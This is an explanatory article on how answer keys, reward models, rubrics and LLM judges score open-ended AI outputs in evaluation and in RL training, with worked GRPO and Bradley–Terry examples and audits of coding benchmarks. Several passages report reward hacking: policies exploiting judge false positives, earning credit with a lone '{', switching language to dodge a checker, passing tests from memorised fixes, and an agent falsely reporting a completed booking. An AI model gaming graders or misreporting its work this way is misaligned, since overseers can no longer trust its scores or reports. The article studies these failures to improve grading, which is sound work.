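# How reward models and fixed rubrics grade open-ended AI outputs

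## What is graded, and against what

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions that have no single right wording, and often no single right answer. Their developers still need to score each answer, either to measure how good a model is or to train it to do better. A grader is any procedure that turns an output into a score, such as a line of code that compares two strings, a suite of software tests, a second model, or a person with a marking sheet. For open-ended work, developers mostly choose between comparing the output with a predetermined correct answer, using a model trained to predict what people prefer, and having another language model apply a list of written criteria. Each method measures something slightly different from what the developer cares about, which causes most of the difficulties in this field.

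### One question and several graders

A patient might write to a health chatbot: "I'm 58 and my chest has felt tight since this morning. It eases when I sit down. Can it wait until my appointment on Monday?" A good reply, whether two lines or two pages long, tells the patient to get emergency care now, explains why, and does not claim to know the diagnosis.

The cheapest way to score the reply is with an answer key. The developer writes down the correct answer in advance, such as "seek emergency care", and a program checks whether the reply contains it. This works well in mathematics, where *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule: an output earns 1 if it is equivalent to the stored answer and 0 otherwise. An answer key can also be a set of tests that code must pass, or the state in which a database should end up. Anthropic's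 engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer arrives in an unexpected form. In the patient's case, the program would reject "Call an ambulance now", which is the right advice, and would accept "there is no need to seek emergency care" because it contains the stored phrase.

A reward model doesn't need a written reference answer. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, many thousands of times. The developer then trains a language model on those choices to give any text a single score, which is higher for text that people would prefer. The training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts pairwise choices into scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the aim as one scalar signal that captures human preference.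 The same reward model can score replies about chest pain and wedding speeches, but its scores come without reasons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference-based models tend to overfit to superficial features such as length, formatting and annotators' habits. A long, warm, well-formatted reply to the patient might outscore a blunt one with better advice.

The remaining option is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task, each of which a reply either meets or fails. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a teacher's implicit sense of quality into explicit standards that another marker can apply. A rubric for the patient's question might give five points for telling the patient to get emergency care now, three for explaining that the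 tightness could come from the heart, and two for saying that the cause can't be diagnosed over chat. A language model, called a judge here and a "verifier" in many papers, then reads the reply and marks each item. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

Gunjal and colleagues built a medical training set of 20,166 questions with an average of 7.5 grading criteria each. A language model wrote the criteria from reference answers. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid overcorrection can do harm. An answer key of "150" would check only the dose. The rubric gives five points for applying the formula, five for the dose, four for explaining why the first correction should be partial,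 and fewer points each for showing the calculation and using the patient's data. It also penalizes an answer that gives the full 780 milliequivalents without mentioning the risk.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an answer key is a rubric with one criterion of weight one, so choosing between an answer key and a longer rubric is partly choosing how much of the task to write down. One criterion is rarely enough in health care. According to *ConRub-Med* (2026), feedback on an open-ended medical answer has to capture factuality, completeness, safety and appropriate uncertainty. Physicians can agree on some of these requirements. *RubricsTree* (2026) uses criteria on which a panel of physicians reached strong agreement, including referring emergencies, responding appropriately under uncertainty and avoiding unsafe advice.

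### The goal and the score that stands in for it

The intended goal is what the person who set the task wants, whether or not the grader measures it. Here, the goal is for the patient to get to a hospital in time and understand why they need to go. No program can tell from the text of a reply whether that will happen, so developers train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the goal.

With a rubric, the proxy can diverge from the goal because the judge misapplies a criterion, or because the criteria omit something that matters, even if the judge applies them all correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they trained a small model on medical questions with an accurate judge, then asked three much stronger models to compare its replies with those it gave before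 training. The stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's replies had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. Strong models judging without a rubric are also a proxy, so this does not settle which replies a doctor would choose, but it does suggest that a higher rubric score does not always mean a better reply.

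Informally, reward hacking, or gaming the grader, means raising the proxy reward while failing to serve the intended goal or serving it worse. The term does not imply intent to cheat. It applies, for example, to a model that learns to write longer answers because they score better.

A grader's individual mistakes are either false negatives or false positives. A false negative denies credit to work that deserves it. Anthropic reports an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks on a computer. A task may ask for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for the script at one particular path. An AI agent can then write a working script and still fail. A false positive gives credit to work that does not deserve it. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a common one called "Vacuous Credit", in which judges give high marks on a criterion even though the response lacks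 the information or action the criterion requires.

Graders can also produce false positives when they assess agents, which use tools and take actions over many steps. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what an agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of the world when it finished. An agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only that statement will wrongly count the task as a success.

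### Measuring a model and training one

Developers use the same graders for two jobs, and a grader good enough for one may not be good enough for the other.

In measurement, the grader scores a finished model's answers, and the model doesn't change as a result. The grader's mistakes distort the measured score, but they stay consistent, so a developer can check a sample by hand, estimate how often the grader errs and allow for it. Some broken graders can even be spotted from the results. When a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, Anthropic advises suspecting the task or the grader before the model.

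Training uses the score to update the model, which researchers call the policy. The policy adapts to whatever earns a high score, including the grader's mistakes. If the grader gives credit for vague advice, the policy will produce more of it, and the grader error rate that the developer measured before training will no longer indicate the current one.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured a judge's errors before and during training. They checked it against a reference panel of stronger judges kept out of training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, they compared a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the panel's majority vote on answers to 1,000 medical prompts. The two agreed on 82.9% of the individual criteria, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives, error rates that many people would accept. They then trained a policy against that judge and, every 25 steps,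 examined the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of those new credits early in training and 65% by the end.

These percentages have different bases (all judgments in the first case, only newly credited criteria in the second), so they don't show the error rate rising from 10% to 65%. The evidence for adaptation is that the rejected share rose during the training run. With a stronger judge, which agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not climb. Both the policy and the cheap judge are weak by 2026 standards, and the team could afford only one run per configuration, though two larger policies showed the same climb under the cheap judge.

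### How a score changes a model

The training method is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a score. Lambert introduces it with the example of a thermostat controller that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Over many rounds, without being given the rule, it settles on heating when the room is cold because doing so earns points.

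For a language model one round is short:

1. The training program takes a prompt from a collection.
2. The policy writes a complete reply, or several.
3. The grader gives each reply one score.
4. The program adjusts the policy's internal parameters slightly, so that the words of high-scoring replies become more likely and those of low-scoring replies less likely.

It then repeats this with new prompts. Most recipes penalize drifting too far from the starting model, since that model already writes well and the score is only a proxy.

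Step 4 needs a definition of "high". A score of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. An older method, PPO, handles this by training a second network to predict what score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and compares each reply with its siblings. The policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and the program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

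value of a reply = (its score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a value above zero more likely and replies with a value below zero less likely. Every word in a reply gets the same value as the whole reply. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared distance between each score and the group's mean. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16, but a group of four is enough to show how this works.

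Here are four imaginary replies to the patient with the tight chest, scored on the ten-point rubric above. The last two columns repeat the calculation after the judge has made one mistake.

| Reply | Correct score | GRPO value | Score with one wrong mark | GRPO value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: emergency care now; may be the heart; a chat cannot diagnose it | 1.0 | +1.41 | 1.0 | +0.86 |
| B: emergency care now; may be the heart | 0.8 | +0.47 | 0.8 | −0.12 |
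| C: emergency care now, and nothing more | 0.5 | −0.94 | 0.5 | −1.59 |
| D: may be the heart; a chat cannot diagnose it; see your doctor on Monday | 0.5 | −0.94 | 1.0 | +0.86 |

With correct marks, the mean is 0.7. The distances from it are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. Their squares average 0.045, and the square root of that is 0.212. Dividing each distance by 0.212 gives the values in the third column. The values are positive for A and B and negative for C and D, so training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely.

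C and D tie, even though C would get the patient to hospital and D might lead to the patient's death. They tie because an explanation and a disclaimer together carry as much weight as the advice itself. This is a fault in the rubric, since the judge applied it correctly.

If the judge wrongly accepts "see your doctor on Monday" as meeting the emergency-care criterion, D's score rises to 1.0, the mean rises to 0.825, and the standard deviation falls to 0.205. Training then reinforces the dangerous reply as strongly as the best one. It also slightly discourages B, even though B's score has not changed. This happens because GRPO scores each reply relative to its group, so one false positive changes how training treats the whole group.

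The division also preserves only the relative distances between scores, so scores of 0.70, 0.68, 0.65 and 0.65 produce the same four values as the correct scores in the table. When a policy's replies are all about equally good, a small grading error can therefore count as much as a real difference in quality would elsewhere. If all the scores in a group are equal, every distance is zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison.

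GRPO has no step that checks whether a score is correct. *DeepSeekMath* says that training methods in general "fully TRUST the signal of the reward function". It adds that about 20% of the annotations are incorrect even in PRM800K, a collection of math solutions that trained annotators carefully marked.

### From preferences to rubrics

Grading against human preferences came first. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents from people's choices between samples of their behaviour, and from 2019 researchers applied the same idea to language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the standard method, which centres on a reward model, and ChatGPT made it famous. Researchers then turned to answers that a program can check. In late 2024 the Tülu 3 team, which documented its model openly, coined the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on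 tasks such as mathematics, and DeepSeek R1 popularised the approach soon after. For tasks that a program cannot check, researchers began to write down criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces this work back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applied one fixed list of principles to every prompt. Criteria specific to each prompt followed. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, used physicians' criteria to measure models, and Gunjal and colleagues turned rubrics into a training reward the same year. By January 2026 Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, were looking for criteria that developers could reuse across questions, because writing a new rubric for each one is too expensive. Developers have mostly added the newer graders to the older ones rather than replacing them.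 The final stage of DeepSeek R1's training, for example, combined checkable answers with reward models of human preference.

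## Grading against a fixed correct answer

An answer key gives the correct answer, but a program still has to decide whether a model's answer is equivalent to it. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings. A strict comparison marks correct answers wrong when they are written in an unexpected form, and a loose one accepts wrong answers that resemble the correct one. Switching between the two can change the same model's score by many points.

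### Comparing text, numbers and formulas

The strictest method compares the model's answer with the key character by character. It almost never accepts a wrong final answer, but it rejects correct answers written in a different form from the key. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which seven islands each have a one-in-five chance of holding treasure, and the question asks for the probability that exactly four of them do. The key is 448/15625. A model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the string match rejected it.

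A common fix is to normalise both strings before comparing them, by deleting spaces, dollar signs and other typesetting marks. This removes only the differences the programmer thought of, so a fraction and its decimal form may still count as different answers.

A grader with a numerical tolerance converts the answer and the key to numbers and accepts the answer if the two are close enough. With a relative tolerance of 0.0001, an answer a matches a key k when |a − k| ≤ 0.0001 × |k|. Without a suitable tolerance, a grader can reject a correctly rounded answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where the key was "96.124991…". The two differ by about 0.005%, so the answer would have passed with a tolerance of 0.0001. The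 same researcher also found ambiguous task descriptions, and tasks with random elements that no agent could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and ran the model in a less constrained scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools), the score rose to 95%. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed, so it is unclear how much of the 53-point rise came from fixing the rigid matching.

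A symbolic equivalence checker reads both answers as mathematical expressions and tests whether algebra turns one into the other, so x(x + 1) matches x² + x. It can compare only what it can parse, and it takes little account of context. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based checkers have difficulty matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90° in a geometry problem.

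*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures such failures without needing anyone to mark answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any checker that rejects one of these rewrites has made a mistake. The table shows the results for four widely used checkers. Math-Verify is a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI software, and LaTeX is the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas.

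| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math line | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade: exact string, then number, then symbols | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions it could not parse (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

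The simplest checker scored highest, but the scores don't rank the methods overall, because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle and real models do not produce the rewrites at equal rates. The difference between the two Math-Verify rows is more worrying. They come from the same library with different settings, yet they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs, mostly because of trivial details such as a line break or a final full stop. Papers that report a model's accuracy rarely specify which setting they used.

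Xin also tested wrong answers that were off by one. Three of the checkers rejected them all. The cascade, which uses the tolerance of 0.0001, rejected them when the correct answer was below 10,000. From 10,000 upward, it accepted every one it could judge, because 10,001 is within 0.01% of 10,000. The tolerance that would have marked "96.12" correct therefore also accepts some miscounts. To set the tolerance, a developer has to know whether the number is a measurement, which deserves credit when rounded, or a count, which has to be exact.

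All these methods grade only the final answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, notes that a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive if the goal includes sound reasoning.

### Running the work

Correct code can be written in too many ways to grade by comparing text, so developers run it. A unit test gives part of a program a known input and checks the output. A test suite can accept any program that behaves correctly, however it is written, but it will also accept a program that fails only on cases the tests leave out. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for patches (sets of code changes) that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks it sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. That figure is the share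 of tasks whose tests can be exploited, and a programmer who wasn't trying to exploit them would submit such patches less often.

A grader can check the outcome of an agent's work, such as the final state of files, settings or database records. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, inspects the site's database to confirm that an order exists. The agent may reach that state by any route. Anthropic advises against testing for a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate.

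Checking only the end state can pass an agent that skipped a required step. For example, a refund can appear in the database even though the agent never checked who the customer was. Anthropic's sample refund task therefore combines the end-state check with a required identity check and a limit of $100. An end-state check can also fail an agent that reaches a good state the designer did not foresee. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ²-bench this way, with a better solution for the customer.

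Some automatic task checkers are quite accurate. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes one for scientific tasks that an agent carries out at a command line. Two annotators judged 200 sample results without knowing the expected verdicts, and the checker was compared with the labels they agreed on. It wrongly accepted 2 of 100 invalid results and wrongly rejected 2 of 100 valid ones. Its mistakes mainly involved numerical tolerance and geometric equivalence, so even a much more elaborate grader can misjudge whether an answer is close enough. The researchers made the invalid results by deliberately altering task outputs, which makes these cleaner test cases than the odd outputs a policy produces during training.

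### Giving the key to a judge

The loosest method gives a judge the question, the correct answer and the candidate answer, and the judge decides whether the two answers match. A judge can recognize that 180 minutes and three hours are the same answer. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as a judge on 114 constructed cases, including exact answers, changed notation, integers that were off by one, and empty answers. It graded 99.1% of the cases correctly, and its only error was accepting an empty answer.

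Judges have done much worse on real outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* compared a rule-based checker with a judge on 500 mathematics answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a response that garbled the sum and left its answer boxes empty when the correct answer was −50. The two tests used different judges and different material, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer who had seen only the 99.1% would have expected far fewer errors on these 500 answers.

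Huang and colleagues measured rule-based checking in more detail by running three checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, after checking them against human annotators. When a checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They missed more correct answers from stronger models, which is a problem for training such models, because the problems that only strong models can solve tend to have answers in complicated forms.

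They then combined the methods, using a rule-based checker first and sending only the answers it rejected to a judge. In training runs with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the policy's average over six benchmarks peaked at 57.3 with this hybrid and at 55.0 with rules alone. The hybrid took 25.7% more training time. Fine-tuning the judge to recognise more correct answers did not help further. The policy learned that a lone "{" could earn credit, and the run collapsed.

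*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared Math-Verify with 13 judges on 168 cases and trained policies with both kinds of grader. It found that a strong judge matters most when the answers are hard to verify. Gupta and Joshi cite a trained judge that was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but the policy that learned from it scored only 0.8 points higher. For short numerical answers, then, using rules first and a judge for the answers the rules reject seems a reasonable default. The case for a judge grows as the answers become formulas, sets or sentences.

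### What the audits of coding tests found

SWE-bench measures whether an agent can fix real software. Each task comes from a bug report, called an issue, that the developers of an open-source Python project resolved. The agent sees the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, which come from the developers' fix. The agent succeeds only if its patch passes those tests and doesn't break any older ones.

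Developers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, and a different correct repair may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described an early attempt to remove such tasks. Ninety-three software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and flagged 61.1% for tests that valid solutions might fail. In one task, the issue reported that the library scikit-learn ignored a setting, but passing the test required a warning message whose exact wording scikit-learn's developers had settled in a discussion that the agent could not read. OpenAI dropped any task to which at least one reviewer seriously objected, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

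Even that screening missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, enforcing code details that the task had left open. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for functions that the task had never requested. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

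A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how tests can be too narrow. The issue is a request for a diagram-drawing feature to take account of Python's type hints. The developers' fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name but the issue never mentions. If an agent solves the problem with a function of any other name, the test file fails to load and none of its tests run.

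The example of a too-wide test comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The task is to fix the function `nthroot_mod`, which finds roots in modular arithmetic but misses the root zero in some equations. The developers fixed this issue together with two others, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only this one. Models often fixed it correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

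The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, which one would expect to be broken more often than the rest. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any broken tasks among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. That still leaves little room to measure improvement at the top of the scale. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would have scored only about three points higher.

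A test that is too narrow rejects sound work, but a model can still pass it by remembering the original repair from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added this parameter in version 4.1.

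*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) tested the same suspicion on existing submissions. Its method flags tasks whose tests require something a reasonable correct repair might lack, loosens that one requirement, and regrades the old patches without running any agent. On flagged tasks, 90% of 2,434 failed patches failed only the tests for the requested repair and broke nothing else in the program, compared with 51% of 812 on unflagged tasks. Many of the failed patches passed once the requirement was loosened.

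After the first audit, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, but it later withdrew that advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the task descriptions, tests and model attempts and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), which OpenAI rounds to about 30%. Nobody gave the unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so the true figure could be higher.

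Some of the Pro tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested change, so incomplete repairs passed. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. An audit of failures is less likely to catch this fault than any other, because the incomplete repairs are recorded as passes.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later repaired the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. One task asks for a new cache, which stores data so that a program can reuse it. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes. The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30% because the two measure different things. For 223 of the 480, the only task-specific change was to the files that run the tests and read their results. The fault closest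 to OpenAI's complaint, a tested requirement that the task never states, affected 141 tasks.

Claude Opus 5 succeeds on 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so flaws in the benchmark probably caused most of the failures that had seemed to show the limits of the best models. The figure may be slightly too high, though, because the team looked for broken tasks partly by studying the failed runs of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

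### Passing the tests and being good enough

The audits mostly concern good work that tests reject, but METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied work that tests accept. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also included patches that the projects had actually adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR scaled the models' results to that baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the score from the tests, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

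Many of the rejections were about style and the project's conventions, but some patches broke other code or did not fix the fault. The agents, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would have revised the patch after the first review. The models may therefore have been capable of acceptable work, but the result shows that the share of patches that pass the tests overstates the share a maintainer would accept.

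One of METR's results seems to contradict OpenAI's finding. METR also gave the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a patch worth merging. The results surely differ partly because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. The standards also differ. OpenAI counts a rejected patch as a false negative if it fixes the fault, but a maintainer can fairly reject the same patch because its code is ugly. And 27 issues are too few to establish a rate.

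### When the key is wrong

If the stored answer is wrong, even a grader that compares answers accurately will reject the correct answer and reward responses that make the same mistake.

Benchmarks written by experts can still contain errors. FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, many of which would take a researcher hours or days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to a breakdown on systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which matches that figure. The update changed both the wording of problems and the reference procedures for marking them, so the figure does not mean that 42% of the stored answers were wrong. Scores from before and after the update are not strictly comparable.

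Answer keys for hard problems are especially prone to errors because few people can check them, and a wrong key looks like a model's failure until someone solves the problem independently. Easier material has errors too. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of small programming problems, are wrong. They also report wrong annotations for 62% of a sample of database-query tasks.

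An answer key can also conflict with the task's instructions. Anthropic reports that METR found several such tasks in the benchmark it uses to estimate how long a task AI agents can complete. The instructions were to optimise something until it reached a stated score, but the grader required a higher score, so an agent that stopped at the stated one failed. Models that ignored the target and kept optimising did better, so the benchmark penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions.

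### What one refusal does in training

In training, a false negative pushes the model away from a correct answer. The GRPO formula from the previous section shows by how much. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem, three of them correct, and the checker gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.29. If one of the correct answers is "0.5" and the checker accepts only "1/2", the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433, and the advantage of the rejected answer becomes −0.58.

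| Answers | Score with correct marks | GRPO value | Score with one refusal | GRPO value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, written "1/2" | 1 | +1.29 | 1 | +1.73 |
| One correct, written "0.5" | 1 | +1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Five wrong | 0 | −0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |

The rejected answer's value drops from +1.29 to −0.58, the same as that of the wrong answers. Training now makes both its notation and the reasoning that led to it less likely. The two recognised answers are reinforced more than they should be, and the wrong ones are penalised less.

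The harm from marking a correct answer wrong depends on the difficulty of the problem. If only one of the eight answers is correct and the checker marks it wrong, all eight scores are zero and the policy learns nothing from a problem it had just managed to solve. If all eight are correct and the checker marks one wrong, the policy should learn nothing from the group, but it learns about notation alone, because the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38.

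False negatives, where the checker rejects a correct answer, also tend to cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which these errors were clearly correlated across eight answers to the same problem, though the problems' difficulty may explain part of that. An awkwardly written reference answer can therefore lead the checker to reject every correct answer to a problem. In another study they cite, a policy trained with an ordinary rule-based checker reached an average score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected the false negatives.

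Policies adapt to a strict checker where they can. Some learn to put the final answer in the box that Math-Verify looks for, which is harmless. In one controlled experiment, the checker rejected answers in English, and the policy began to answer in Chinese. False positives are still the more dangerous error, since they reward wrong work. In an experiment on code generation with random grading errors, the trained policy scored 20.8 with clean grading, 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. The grader was equally informative overall in both noisy cases. This is a reasonable argument for strict rules in training, as long as the developer knows how much correct work they reject.

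### Writing a key that holds up

Most of the failures above happen because the grader's checks don't match the task's requirements. The fixes that Anthropic and Dan et al. describe, along with Xin's test of the checkers, suggest working in the following order.

1. **State every tested requirement in the task.** Dan and colleagues' engineers worked to one rule. If a hidden test checks a behaviour, the task must describe that behaviour, without describing the code that produces it. For other kinds of work the same rule covers units, rounding, file names, and whether a threshold is something to reach or to exceed. When the engineers could not state a requirement without giving the solution away, they discarded the task.
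2. **Try the comparison on answers with known verdicts.** Rewrite the key as a decimal, add a full stop or a line break, and see whether the grader still accepts it. Then submit a near miss and an empty answer, which it should refuse.
3. **Prove that the task is solvable.** Write a reference solution and run it through the same grader. Anthropic recommends this because it tests the task and the grader's configuration together. Dan and colleagues also submitted an empty patch to each of their 642 tasks and confirmed that it always failed.
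4. **Let someone solve it blind.** After each repair to a task description, Dan and colleagues gave the new text to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the repair only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. A reference solution can't reveal a missing requirement, because its author already knew what the tests would check.
5. **Read the failures.** The transcript usually shows whether the agent made a mistake or the grader refused valid work. If the key was at fault, correct it and grade the stored outputs again. Read a sample of the passes as well, because an incomplete solution that passes will never appear among the failures.

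## Training a reward model on human comparisons

An answer key can't grade a wedding speech, or most of what makes a good reply to a worried patient. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes training on such tasks as reinforcement learning with the reward function missing. The training program can compute exactly how each new word changes the text, but it has no rule for deciding whether the finished text is good. Developers replace the missing function by asking people which of two texts they prefer and fitting a model to their choices.

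### From choices to scores

To collect the data, a developer samples two outputs for each prompt, usually from a model already trained to follow instructions. A person picks the better output, and the developer labels it "chosen" and the other "rejected". After training on many such pairs, the reward model supplies the reward for the policy's outputs.

People compare outputs instead of scoring them out of ten because comparisons are often easier and more reliable, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Two raters who would give the same reply a five and an eight may still agree that it is better than another reply. Many preference datasets now contain choices made by a language model rather than a person, and a reward model trained on those choices predicts which output the language model would choose.

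The scoring model is itself a language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how developers usually replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. These scalar reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally handle unfamiliar text better. They process a prompt and an output once and return a score without generating any text, which takes little enough compute to score the huge number of outputs that a training run produces.

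### The Bradley–Terry model

The raters supply choices and the developer wants scores, so training needs a formula that connects them. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs. The sigmoid function turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero into 0.5. Training then minimises a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice that the rater actually made:

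loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model scores two replies to the patient with the tight chest, giving reply A 1.2 and reply B 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 0.73. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chooses B, to which the model gave a probability of 0.27, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31.

| Gap, r_A − r_B | Probability that A wins | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
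|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training on a pair raises the score of the output the rater chose and lowers the other, in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave to that choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, this factor is 0.27 when the rater chose A and 0.73 when the rater chose B. Pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly therefore barely change it, while a choice it gave a low probability changes it a lot. This is useful when the model was wrong, but an unlikely choice changes the model just as much when it comes from a rater's careless click.

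The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes neither the prediction nor the loss. Since raters compare replies to the same prompt, the model could add a different constant for every prompt and fit the data equally well. A score of 1.2 for a medical reply therefore can't be compared with a score of 1.2 for a wedding speech, and no score marks where a reply becomes acceptable. If both replies to the patient are dangerous, the less dangerous one still gets the higher score.

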